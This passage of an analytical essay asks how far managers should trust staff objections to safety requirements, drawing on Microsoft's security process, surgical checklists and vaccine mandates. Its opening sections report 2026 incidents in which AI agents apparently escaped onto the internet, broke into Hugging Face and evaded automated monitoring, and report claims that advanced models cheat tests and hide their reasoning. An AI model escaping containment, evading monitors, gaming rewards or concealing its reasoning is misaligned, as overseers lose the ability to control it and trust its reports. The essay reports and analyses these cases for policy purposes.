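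The same dates also support listening to staff. In May, some of OpenAI's employees knew that its models were getting onto the internet without permission. Hugging Face didn't know, and regulators had little chance of finding out. In the European Union, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the model behind most of the intrusion was never on the market. It adds that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, found that the agents evaded automated checks but made less effort to avoid humans. If that is typical, people who watch the models may notice things the company's software misses.

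### Warnings that executives set aside

Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (September 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed.

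An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, saw the messages, so the account doesn't rest only on the employees' memories. It would still help to know how many other warnings the executives received that year and how many proved unfounded. But the executives could have checked this warning without that figure, by asking what monitoring the tests had. OpenAI later made monitoring one of the four parts of its plan to prevent a repeat, which suggests that the two employees had found a real gap.

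The executives' reported answer also shows that visibility can mislead managers as easily as staff. They could see the launch date and the consequences of missing it, but they hadn't yet seen a model break into another company. NASA's managers, who had to keep launches on schedule, were in a similar position.

Staff had raised other security concerns for years. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from November 2026, cites five people who said employees began warning leaders and the board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Three of the people said OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments (sandboxes) where it tests models. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily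 in security and now reviews it regularly.

The people who criticised the sandboxes were worried about attackers getting in, but in July the models got out. A warning can be right about a weak point and wrong about who will exploit it, so a manager who waits for an employee to predict the exact accident will wait too long. Warnings repeated for four years can also start to seem routine. For much of that time, an executive could have answered that the company had managed perfectly well, although in 2023 an outsider broke in and took details of GPT-4, one of OpenAI's models.

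### The reports of November 2026

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The sources gave two main reasons. First, developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at getting the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing safety measures. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but some of the most advanced models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking it.

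The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix these problems. Others weren't convinced and wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Another debate was over whether to keep the most advanced models for internal use only, though Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports researchers' warnings that testing and using them inside a company is also risky. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the dangers were, and some feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

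An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. The spokesperson said that Anthropic might hold models back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills reported, neither spokesperson denied that employees were worried.

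Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed people, some of them outside the two companies, which together employ about 16,000 people by LinkedIn's count. "Many employees" could therefore mean 30 people or 3,000, and reporters tend to hear from those worried enough to talk. Staff who say their employer's best product is unfit to sell are usually speaking against their own interest, but readers can't check that when the sources are unnamed. Other outlets, including Business Today and Daily Sabah, repeated the story without adding sources, so it is still one piece of evidence.

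Some of the story fits what people have said under their own names. Mills quotes Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making models behave as intended), who wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. An inspector could also check the story's most useful claims. A regulator who wants to know whether models hide their reasoning can ask both companies for their test results and how many times it happened, though she probably wouldn't have known to ask if staff hadn't talked.

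### Objections that rest on "nothing has gone wrong"

An engineer who opposes a safety review because nothing has gone wrong in her five years at the company has given her manager almost no evidence about the danger. The same is true if she says the review has never caught anything on her team, or that the team skipped it in March and the launch went fine. A manager should give these objections little weight, however sincere they are and however many colleagues with equally short records repeat them.

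The claim is much stronger when it covers the whole company. If 3,000 people worked for five years, or 15,000 staff-years, without a serious incident, the company could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in 5,000 staff-years. At that rate, a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time. A company that had justified a review by assuming a rate of one in 1,000 would have to reconsider, unless the review had kept the rate down.

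But a lack of recorded incidents is evidence of safety only if somebody was looking for them. The New York Times reported that after a later escape, OpenAI reviewed its records and found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time. Company records also provide little evidence about the chance of a disaster large enough to ruin the company or harm thousands of people. At the same level of confidence, five years without such a disaster rule out only a yearly chance above about 45 per cent.

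Accidents are hard for staff to see, but this doesn't weaken burden claims or other objections about things staff see for themselves, such as how their colleagues really fill in the form. It also doesn't affect authority claims, which don't depend on anyone's experience of accidents.

An engineer who says of a safety requirement, "This isn't worth the time," sees how much time it takes but not how often accidents happen. Her manager should accept her figure for the time and get the accident rate from company-wide records, or from other companies if those records don't go back far enough.

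Staff who want stricter rules deserve the same treatment. An employee who has watched agents use the internet without permission is reporting an event, and her manager should find out what happened before the next test. If she has seen nothing unusual but says a model will eventually escape, she is making a forecast. She may be right, but her job gives her forecast no more weight than that of an outsider who has read the same articles.

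## What happened when organisations imposed safety rules on reluctant staff

A company whose own records are too short can look at other organisations' experience. Microsoft stopped work on Windows in 2002 so its developers could look for security flaws, and two years later it made a security process compulsory for nearly all its software. From July 2010, hospitals in Ontario had to report publicly how often their surgical teams used a safety checklist. In both cases, a smaller group had tried the measure before the people in charge extended it to thousands of others, and flaws or deaths were counted afterwards. Microsoft's rule seems to have worked for years, until the company neglected parts of its security. Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but patients' survival did not clearly improve.

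### Two months without new features

In 2001, two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, hit Microsoft's products. The company already had a team, at first only two or three people, that was supposed to read all the code in Windows and report security flaws. Steve Lipner, who took over the team that year, calls this "a completely naive approach" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. The team turned to training developers to find the flaws in their own code.

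Late in 2001, the developers of .NET, a set of tools for building software, became the first group to stop their usual work and do only security training, reviews and testing. The decision was their own, and Michael Howard, who helped train them, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that some newly discovered bugs prompted it.

On 15 January 2002, Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates emailed every full-time employee. He wrote that when adding a feature competed with fixing a security problem, "we need to choose security". His reason was largely commercial, since he thought customers wouldn't use Microsoft's new services unless they trusted them. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo and suggested it might be a publicity exercise. Gates had cited a change to the Outlook email program as a model, but the article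 pointed out that Microsoft had made it only after years of public humiliation.

The Windows division then stopped ordinary development for February and March. More than 8,000 developers, program managers and testers took part, according to Lipner, in *Practical Assurance*. If they all worked on nothing else, the review took over 1,300 years of staff time. It also delayed the .Net Server products and a test version of Microsoft's database software, as eWeek's *Microsoft Puts Meat Behind Security Push* reported. (Anthropic's delay to its next model in 2026 was of similar length.)

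There seems to be no published record of Windows developers objecting to the halt. Most accounts come from people who ran it, and a developer who resented it had little reason to say so in print. Two of the organisers, Lipner and Howard, hint at reluctance in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005), where they write that the reviews disrupted teams' plans and schedules and would have been much harder without active support from top management.

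Developers would have had some grounds for complaint. Lipner told Infosecurity Magazine that the halt was chaotic, that the organisers were only one step ahead of the developers, and that their methods for working out how an attacker might get in were "immature and pretty awful". He counts trying to teach ordinary developers penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weak points) among the organisers' biggest mistakes, because most people won't be good at it. An engineer who called that training a waste of her time in 2002 would have been right, by Lipner's own later judgement. But Lipner says the developers also found and fixed many flaws, so the failure of the training wouldn't make the whole halt a waste.

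### The process becomes compulsory

In 2004, Lipner's group asked Microsoft's leaders to make the security work permanent. Steve Ballmer, then chief executive, said "we're going to do this, and we're not going to discuss it anymore", and the meeting ended early. The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) took effect on 1 July.

The SDL added security work at every stage of building a product. During design, the team had to list what an attacker might want and how they might get it (threat modelling). During coding, the team had to scan the code with automated tools, have trained developers read it, and feed the program malformed data to see whether it broke (fuzz testing). Two to six months before the product was finished, a security team from outside the product group carried out a final review. The reviewers questioned the developers and rechecked bugs that the product team had first marked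 as security problems but later decided were harmless. Rechecking these bugs made it harder for a team in a hurry to pass the review by relabelling its flaws.

According to Lipner and Howard, the rule covered software likely to handle personal information, run inside an organisation or connect to a network. Other software, such as games for very young children, was exempt provided that it didn't weaken the security of the computer it ran on. The exemption spared some developers from requirements that would have protected almost nobody.

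Published accounts contain one clear staff objection. Mark Cartwright, a security manager at Microsoft, recalls in the company's anniversary collection that when his colleagues extended the SDL to all products, teams often criticised it as "too Windows-centric". The objection was a factual claim about how the teams' own products differed from Windows, which they knew well. The security staff accepted it and let the requirements vary by type of product, but they exempted no one and kept a single compulsory process. The objectors improved the rule even though Ballmer had already ended discussion of whether to have it.

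Lipner seems to have worried about overloading developers as well. In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, he says that his group didn't want to impose "needless mandates and needless uniformity". He advised his successor to insist that everything in the SDL be effective, because Microsoft had more than 30,000 people in development roles. The SDL's training course typically took half a day. If 30,000 people each spent half a day on useless training, they would waste 15,000 working days, or about 65 years of one person's work.

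### Whether the software became safer

Lipner and Howard compared the number of security bulletins, Microsoft's public notices about flaws, in the first year of two versions of Windows for servers. Microsoft built Windows 2000 before the new process existed and Windows Server 2003 with most of it in place. The newer version had fewer bulletins, and less serious ones. Its web server had only one bulletin in two years, for a component that Microsoft left switched off unless customers chose to install it. Lipner and Howard wrote that it would be premature to draw firm conclusions from such small samples.

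Later counts were consistent with this. Microsoft's figures, quoted in Softpedia's *Is Windows Vista Really 50 to 87 more Secure than Windows XP*, show 12 security issues in the first six months of Windows Vista, compared with 36 for its predecessor. If both versions had been equally prone to such issues, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

The number of publicly discovered flaws depends on the quality of the code, but also on how many people are looking, which products they prefer to attack, and whether they publish what they find or sell it. In *Microsoft's Security Development Life Cycle (SDL) Metrics*, Hulme describes a dispute over these counts. A critic named Lindstrom had offered several reasons why they might be falling, some unrelated to how Microsoft wrote its software. Hulme found some of the reasons dubious and others worth considering.

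Applying the same test to old and new software gives a fairer measure, because the result doesn't depend on how many people were hunting for flaws. Dan Kaminsky, an outside security researcher, fuzz-tested several versions of Microsoft Office. According to Lipner, he found 126 exploitable flaws in Office 2003 and seven potential ones in Office 2010, a fall of 94 per cent. In the Infosecurity Magazine interview, Lipner gives the first figure as almost a hundred, which makes the fall about 93 per cent. But the SDL required teams to run fuzz tests themselves, so Kaminsky was looking for the kind of flaw they had practised removing. His results are weaker evidence about other kinds of flaw.

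The SDL also missed flaws, including a serious one in Vista that Microsoft had to repair in 2007. In *SDL Lessons learned from MS07-017*, Stone (2007) admitted that people outside the company regularly asked him why the SDL hadn't caught it, a question he considered fair and had asked himself. Judging whether the process worked also required knowing how many flaws it had prevented, so this one didn't prove that it had failed, as a developer who disliked the SDL might have argued. Lipner and Howard had never claimed that it would catch everything. They wanted staff to trace each missed flaw to its cause and change the tools or training accordingly.

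There is fairly good evidence that compulsory security work made Microsoft's desktop and server software safer, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the compulsion. Microsoft didn't exempt a group of similar products for comparison, and over the same years its engineers also improved the compiler, the program that turns a developer's code into a form a computer can run. Developers could then protect their software against whole classes of attack by changing a few compiler settings. This takes hardly any staff time, so staff have little to object to and little reason to fake compliance.

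### What the security work cost

Lipner and Howard wrote that the benefits of the SDL outweighed its costs, but they gave no figure for the costs. Nobody seems to have recorded what the product teams expected to lose, so we can't tell whether they exaggerated. A company that wants to learn how far to trust its staff's predictions would have to write them down before a rule takes effect and compare them with timesheets a year later.

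A rough calculation shows why teams might have thought the process cost more than it saved. *A Decade of SDL* cites an estimate by the Aberdeen Group, a research firm, that dealing with one security incident costs about $300,000 on average. At an invented figure of $800 for a day of a developer's time, 15,000 days of training cost $12 million, as much as 40 incidents. One flaw in Windows could easily cause more than 40 incidents, but most of them would happen to Microsoft's customers. A team that counted only its own losses could therefore wrongly conclude that the rule wasn't worth the money, even if its arithmetic was correct.

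Ballmer later blamed Vista's commercial failure on decisions that improved security but reduced compatibility, so that some older programs and equipment no longer worked with it, according to Schneier, in *Ballmer Blames the Failure of Windows Vista on Security*. His account would support a developer who had warned in 2004 that tighter security would annoy customers. Her warning would have been a sound claim about the burden of the security rules, but it wouldn't show that Vista was any less secure. Ballmer also had reasons to prefer this explanation, since it blames an expensive failure on a worthwhile goal.

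### A safety routine that Microsoft dropped

Twenty-one years after Gates's memo, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the email of senior American officials. They had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's computers use to certify that a person has logged in, which let them forge that certification. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the United States government set up to study major computer attacks, investigated. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and concluded that the company had drifted from the principles of the 2002 memo.

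The stolen key dated from 2016 and should have stopped working long before 2023. Microsoft's staff used to replace such keys by hand, so that a stolen one would eventually become useless. In 2021, after a large outage of its cloud services, the company stopped doing this. It hadn't finished building an automatic system, and it had no alert to warn staff about old keys. The board found that if Microsoft had kept replacing keys by hand or finished the automatic system, the 2016 key wouldn't have been valid in 2023.

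The board didn't report whether engineers had asked to stop replacing keys manually. If they did, they may well have had a point, because work that can take down a cloud service endangers customers. Microsoft could have removed the burden and kept the protection by automating key replacement, as Google had already done wherever it could. Instead, Microsoft dropped the manual routine before an automatic one was ready, which left customers without the protection of either.

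For two years after it dropped manual replacement, Microsoft had no sign that anything was wrong. The State Department discovered the intrusion on 16 June 2023, when an analyst there noticed an alert from a rule that the department's security staff had written. The rule used detailed activity records that Microsoft sold as an extra and that few other victims had bought. Microsoft's investigators later examined 46 theories about how the key had got out, but the company still didn't know the answer when the board finished its work.

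A former Microsoft security engineer who writes the blog Unmitigated Risk thinks the company's commitment to security faded over about fifteen years, more in its fast-growing cloud services than in the Windows team. That would fit the old complaint that the SDL suited Windows best, though other causes are possible. Developers of boxed software can finish their security work before customers install it, but a company that runs a cloud service also has to protect keys and watch for intruders every day. Several of the failures the CSRB listed were in this daily work.

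After the board's report, chief executive Satya Nadella told staff to choose security over other priorities, much as Gates had. He also tied part of senior leaders' pay to progress on the company's security plans and milestones. The blogger worries about tying pay to milestones because leaders can meet them without making customers safer. That would be hollow compliance by the company's most senior staff.

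### The checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's (WHO) surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through before and after an operation to confirm such things as the patient's identity and the procedure. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle and London to New Delhi and Ifakara, in Tanzania. It compares 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The complication rate fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent, and the rate of death in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent.

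Those percentages correspond to about 56 deaths before and 32 after. The fall is large for such a cheap measure, and the WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. But the study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, and surgical death rates were already falling in many places. Staff may also take more care when they know that researchers are counting their patients' complications.

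Some health workers objected to using the checklist in urgent operations because they feared it would delay them. The danger was real, since a delay can kill a bleeding patient. *Impact of surgical checklist and its completion on complications and mortality* reports this objection and cites a 2010 WHO study in which complications and deaths fell in urgent operations too. Its results suggest that any harm from delays was smaller than the checklist's benefit, although the study only compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced.

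Other objections came from surgeons who study the evidence. In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, by Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, a debate published in 2019, David Urbach and Justin Dimick argued that modern hospitals already required most of the steps on the list, and that nobody had shown any one of them to reduce deaths by itself. They found it implausible that going through them together could halve the death rate. Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who had worked on the original study, took the other side. (Gawande disclosed that he earns royalties from writing about checklists.)

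### Ontario's nearly perfect compliance

Ontario's health ministry required public reporting of surgical safety checklist use from July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covered 101 hospitals, all of which had adopted a checklist by September 2010, more than a third of them in April. For each hospital, it compared the three-month period ending three months before the hospital introduced its checklist with the three-month period starting three months after.

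| Outcome, adjusted for differences between patients | Before (109,341 operations) | After (106,370 operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital or within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Death after inpatient surgery | 1.71% | 1.58% |
| Any complication within 30 days | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Unplanned return to the operating room | 1.94% | 1.78% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant, and some other complications became more common. No hospital's death rate changed significantly. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications, and three had significantly more.

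The checklist may still have saved lives, even though the reduction in deaths was not statistically significant. If the fall from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent was real, about 64 fewer people died in those three months. But the results are consistent with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise. They rule out a fall across Ontario as large as the one in the eight hospitals, where the death rate dropped by nearly half.

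Haynes and Gawande objected that Urbach's team had included many minor procedures, such as eye operations, in which hardly anyone dies. This is a reasonable complaint, since six in ten patients went home the same day, but it doesn't explain the gap. Among inpatients, whose death rate was close to that in the original study, deaths fell by only about 8 per cent. Haynes and Gawande also objected that Urbach's team had measured the results too soon after the checklist was introduced. The team had tried longer and shorter periods and got similar results, though surgical teams could take longer still to change how they talk to each other.

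Surgeons and nurses couldn't have told from their own experience whether the checklist reduced deaths. The median hospital performed 654 operations in the three months before it adopted the checklist, which would have led to between four and five deaths at Ontario's average death rate. An 8 per cent reduction would have been less than half a death. Even if the checklist had nearly halved the death rate, the hospital would have gone from about five deaths to two or three, a change that often happens by chance.

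### Ticked boxes

In the first half of 2013, nearly all of Ontario's 97 large community hospitals reported 99 or 100 per cent compliance with the checklist, and the lowest figure was 91.6 per cent. Hospitals usually had a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, decide whether the team had completed the checklist. In an editorial accompanying the study, Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted that teams could be using the checklist that consistently, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014).

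If he was right, much of Ontario's compliance was only on paper. A nurse can tick the box for team introductions while the surgeon is still washing his hands, and the hospital can then report 100 per cent compliance even though nobody introduced themselves.

We can estimate how much hollow compliance would explain the results. Suppose that using the checklist properly cuts deaths by 46 per cent, as Haynes and Gawande report for the eight hospitals, and that just ticking the boxes does nothing. Ontario's 8 per cent fall would then mean that teams used the checklist properly in fewer than one operation in five. Even if the true fall was 20 per cent, at the favourable end of the margin of error, they used it properly in only about 43 per cent of operations. The other explanation is that teams did use the checklist properly and that it prevents far fewer deaths than the original study suggested.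 The published compliance figures don't help us choose between these explanations, because they would be near 100 per cent in either case.

Evidence from England supports the first explanation. Haynes and Gawande note that the National Health Service made the checklist compulsory early on without helping hospitals to introduce it. Hospitals filled in nearly all the forms, but researchers found that meaningful use was patchy.

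Two details of the Ontario study make hollow compliance a less convincing explanation. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 had introduced the checklist with a training programme or some other special effort, so most had done more than hand out a form. Urbach's team also tested whether enthusiasm mattered, assuming that hospitals that adopted the checklist early were keener on it. They found no sign that early adopters gained more than late ones. But the date of adoption is a crude measure of enthusiasm, since a hospital's managers can be eager while its surgeons are not. Nobody recorded how good the training was, either.

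The sceptics were right that Ontario's mandate would not match the pilot study's results. It is less clear whether they were right about the checklist itself. Urbach and Dimick would encourage hospitals to keep using it because they think it improves teamwork, involves nurses more and makes staff more satisfied.

Microsoft's process had two protections against staff complying only on paper that Ontario's lacked. Reviewers from outside the product team examined the work before release, and thousands of strangers attacked it afterwards. A developer who faked her threat model might have fooled the reviewers, but she couldn't have fooled the attackers. In Ontario the hospitals assessed themselves, and the deaths that might have exposed careless use were too rare for any one hospital to learn from. A regulator told that an AI developer reviewed 100 per cent of its launches should therefore ask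 who checked, and what they found when they checked a sample of launches in person.

### Scotland's mandate and South Carolina's volunteers

Scotland is the best counterexample for reluctant staff who might take Ontario as proof that compulsion ruins a good idea. Urbach and colleagues did suggest that teams may perform a checklist less well when they have no choice. Scotland's checklist was compulsory too, but hospitals introduced it with careful support as part of a wider patient safety programme. Haynes and Gawande report that deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39 per cent during the programme, with no such fall among patients admitted without having an operation. That comparison makes a general improvement in hospital care an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't separate the checklist's effect from that of the programme's other surgical improvements. Haynes was also one of the researchers.

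South Carolina let hospitals choose whether to join its Safe Surgery 2015 programme, which gave their teams training, coaching, and help from other hospitals. Deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22 per cent in hospitals that completed the programme but not in the rest of the state. Surveys found that communication in those hospitals improved by 12 per cent and coordination by 3 per cent, and that the hospitals with the biggest improvements had the biggest falls in deaths.

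Urbach and Dimick read the same results differently. They point out that the checklist had no effect on deaths across the whole state. A hospital that finishes a demanding voluntary programme probably has good managers and staff who get on with each other, and it might have improved anyway. Haynes and Gawande accept that teams able to improve are the most likely to use the checklist well, but they argue that even motivated teams need tools. Results from a voluntary programme can't settle this disagreement. Researchers would have to assign hospitals to the programme at random to find out what it would do for those that didn't want it.

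Judging a safety measure only by those who completed it can mislead, even within one hospital. Urbach and Dimick describe a Dutch hospital where the overall death rate didn't fall significantly after the checklist arrived, yet patients whose teams had filled in every item had less than half the odds of dying. That could happen even if the checklist did nothing, because a team that receives a patient bleeding from a car crash may skip part of the form, so the incomplete forms would belong to the patients most likely to die.

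Urbach and Dimick mention only one randomised trial, which took place in two hospitals. It found fewer complications but no statistically significant fall in deaths, and they add that the researchers left out patients whose teams hadn't followed the checklist. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results. In one American study of 6,935 patients, deaths stayed at about 1 per cent while infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 per cent. The study found no significant change in infections after several other kinds of surgery, so the result for bowel surgery may be partly luck.

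### The cases side by side

| Case | Objection | Measure of success | Result | Was the objection right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt in Windows development, 2002 | None on record, though its organiser later criticised the training | Security bulletins in the year after release | Fewer and less serious | Some of the training was a mistake |
| Compulsory SDL at Microsoft, from 2004 | Too closely designed around Windows | Publicly reported flaws, and one outsider's tests of Office | Falls of two-thirds or more, partly for other reasons | Yes, and Microsoft adapted the process but kept it compulsory |
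| Checklist in eight hospitals, 2007–08 | Would delay urgent operations | Deaths before and after | 1.5% to 0.8% | Probably not, going by a later WHO study |
| Checklist reporting in Ontario, from 2010 | Weak evidence that checklists save lives | Deaths in 101 hospitals before and after | 0.71% to 0.65%, possibly by chance | Yes about the size of the benefit, and still disputed about the checklist |
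| Compulsory checklist in Scotland | None reported | Deaths after inpatient surgery | Down 39% during a wider programme | No objection to judge |
| Voluntary programme in South Carolina | Hospitals could decline to join | Deaths after inpatient surgery | Down 22% in hospitals that finished, no change statewide | Nobody had to comply |

In these cases, staff were most clearly right when they objected that a rule didn't fit their work. Microsoft's teams, for example, knew that their products differed from Windows. Supporters and critics both found it harder to predict a rule's overall effect correctly, and testing their predictions required data from beyond any single team or hospital.

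Six cases are too few to show how often objectors are right, and they aren't a fair sample. People remember the Windows halt because Microsoft's security improved, and Microsoft published much of the evidence itself. A company that stopped work for two months and gained nothing would be unlikely to publicise it. Researchers have studied the surgical checklist so closely because its first results were dramatic. Rules with less striking results attract fewer studies, though some may have wasted staff time for decades. The record of objections is also incomplete, because developers and nurses who complained informally to a manager left nothing to cite.

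The harms in these cases were also familiar when the rules began. Microsoft's customers had already suffered from Code Red and Nimda, and hospitals record deaths. Even so, researchers would need roughly 300,000 operations in each period, nearly three times as many as Ontario had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent. Nobody can compare rates before and after a rule for an AI failure that has never happened, but a developer can count near misses and see whether a new requirement makes them rarer.

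## Workarounds and resignations: when staff can make a requirement fail

A developer can count its near misses only if its staff report them. Engineers who resent a requirement can leave incidents out of the report, paste last month's answers into the form, or take a job elsewhere. The feasibility claim is that staff will evade the requirement or leave, that safety will then be worse than without it, and that the requirement should therefore give way.

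A prediction that staff will make a requirement fail can be true without giving them any right to have their way. A driver who parks across a hospital entrance can keep an ambulance out, and the crew may have to persuade him to move, but that doesn't entitle him to a say in where ambulances go. Similarly, a manager has to plan for what staff will do about a rule, but their ability to obstruct it isn't evidence that the rule is wrong.

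### Worse than having no requirement

Evasion alone seldom leaves people less safe than they would be without the rule. Suppose a review halves the risk of a serious incident on every team that does it properly, and 60 per cent of teams fake it. Those teams are as dangerous as before, but the company's total risk still falls by 20 per cent. Withdrawing the review would save some wasted effort but raise the risk again.

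Faked reviews do more harm when someone trusts the records. Suppose executives see 100 per cent compliance and cancel a second check because it now looks redundant, and the cancellation raises every team's risk by half. Total risk is then 20 per cent higher than before the review existed. This danger is realistic, since Ontario's hospitals reported nearly perfect use of the surgical checklist without a clear fall in deaths.

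Departures can also do harm if people take their work somewhere less careful. Suppose a rule halves the risk from staff who stay, while those who leave pose three times their original risk at a company with weaker controls. The rule reduces the total risk if fewer than a fifth of the staff leave. Fewer departures would cancel the benefit if the people leaving were the ones who watch for accidents. Someone who says that a rule will backfire therefore has to predict how many people will leave, who they are and where they will go.

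### The compliance budget

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their answers depended heavily on the personal burdens and benefits of complying, both expected and experienced. The researchers concluded that people comply up to a limit, beyond which compliance drops. They call this limit a budget and advise organisations to use it where compliance matters most. Seventeen interviews can't show how large the budget is, or whether it is larger for engineers at AI developers than for bank clerks.

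If there is such a budget, a new requirement can crowd out an old one. Suppose engineers will put up with four hours of safety work a week and already do three and a half. A new form takes an hour, so they drop half an hour of other safety work of their choosing. If they drop a tedious check that prevents two incidents a year, and the form prevents only one, the form has made the company more dangerous even though everyone fills it in honestly. This is probably the best argument for the feasibility claim, and it applies to useful requirements as well as useless ones. A manager can avoid the problem by removing an hour of less valuable work when the form is introduced.

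Herley (2009), a Microsoft researcher, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people who ignore security advice are often right to. He pointed out that everyone who follows the advice spends effort on it every day, while few people become victims. In his example, an attack hits 1 per cent of users a year and takes up ten hours of each victim's time. That averages six minutes a year per user, so advice that takes more than 0.98 seconds a day wastes more time than the attack.

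Real figures gave similar results. PayPal lost about $8.8 million a year to fraud and had 70 million active users, so the loss was roughly 13 cents per user. That was about a minute of work at the minimum wage. Banks usually refunded their customers, so most of that loss didn't fall on the people reading the advice. Herley also argued that some password rules did nothing against the most common attacks. For example, a long password doesn't protect you if a criminal has installed a program that records every key you press.

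Herley's reasoning carries over to AI developers, but his conclusion may not. Suppose a developer with 3,000 staff has a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that would take up a million hours of outsiders' time. A rule that removed that risk would be worth 10,000 hours of staff time a year, or about 48 seconds per employee per working day. If the accident would take up 100 million hours, the rule would be worth 80 minutes a day. An engineer who counts only the harm to herself will reject both rules, and her refusal will be rational in the narrow sense that she gains nothing by complying. Her reasoning helps to predict what she will do but doesn't justify it, because it leaves out the harm to everyone else.

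Staff who work around a procedure may still be serving its purpose. An engineer who can't wait three days for access to the approved file-sharing tool may encrypt the file and send it another way. Her manager should stop her if that method is unsafe, but should also find out why access takes three days.

### Measures that survive in an unwilling company

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in 2025 that overhead matters even more where leaders don't take the danger seriously. He imagined ten employees who worry about catastrophe inside a company that only claims to take it seriously. They are free to try things but have little influence, so their safety measures have to require few resources and add very little to anyone else's work. If a measure gets in colleagues' way, the company will remove it. Other researchers replied that almost no useful measure leaves everyone's work unchanged,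 so the ten could do less than he hoped.

Shlegeris was describing measures that nobody in power had ordered. A law changes the ten employees' position, because executives who remove a required check may have to answer to a regulator. But those executives still have a reason to comply only on paper. A legislator who expects some companies to be unwilling to comply should prefer requirements that take little staff time and that an outsider can verify, and be ready to pay for inspections of any other requirements.

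### Vaccine mandates: what people said and what they did

In 2021, hospitals, companies and governments began requiring workers to get a Covid-19 vaccine, and many people predicted mass resignations. These mandates let researchers compare threats to leave with actual departures. They are less useful for studying evasion, because a worker has either had an injection or not, whereas an engineer can do a safety review badly.

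KFF's *1 in 4 Workers Say Their Employer Required Them* (2021), a poll by an American health-research organisation, found that a quarter of workers had an employer with a vaccine requirement. Among unvaccinated workers, 37 per cent said they would leave if they had to choose between a vaccine and weekly tests, and about 70 per cent said they would leave if there was no testing option. Only 5 per cent said they had left a job over a requirement.

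The threats were less empty than the gap between 70 and 5 per cent suggests, because most of these workers hadn't yet had to act on them. If requirements had reached a quarter of unvaccinated workers too, the 5 per cent who left would be a fifth of those who faced the choice. A fifth may be too high, because workers who gave in and got vaccinated no longer counted as unvaccinated.

Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital system, was one of the first to impose a vaccine mandate. The Texas Tribune (2021) reported that 24,947 of its workers met the deadlines. The hospital suspended the 178 who had not complied, and 25 of them then got vaccinated. The other 153, about 0.6 per cent of the workforce, resigned or lost their jobs. In May, 117 employees had sued the hospital, according to ABC13's *153 Houston Methodist workers out of jobs after vaccine protest* (2021). The number who sued was a fairly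 good guide to the number who would leave, perhaps because suing takes more commitment than answering a pollster.

The hospital also exempted about 285 people on religious or medical grounds, NBC26 reported. If they had all left instead, its losses would have nearly tripled but stayed below 2 per cent. A hospital can use masks and tests to protect patients from a few unvaccinated nurses, but an AI developer could seldom grant similar exemptions, because exempting someone from a security rule may create the one gap a thief needs.

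In *Association of State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates With Staff Vaccination Coverage*, McGarry, Gandhi and colleagues (2022) compared 12 American states that imposed vaccine mandates on all their nursing homes with 26 that didn't. In states that didn't let staff take tests instead, vaccination coverage ten weeks or more after the announcement was 6.9 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, although the margin of error just included zero. In states that did allow testing, the gain was 3.1 points. The researchers found no significant rise in the share of homes reporting a staff shortage, even in counties that voted Republican, where coverage rose most. They contrast these results with a randomised trial in which a campaign to persuade nursing-home staff to get vaccinated made no significant difference.

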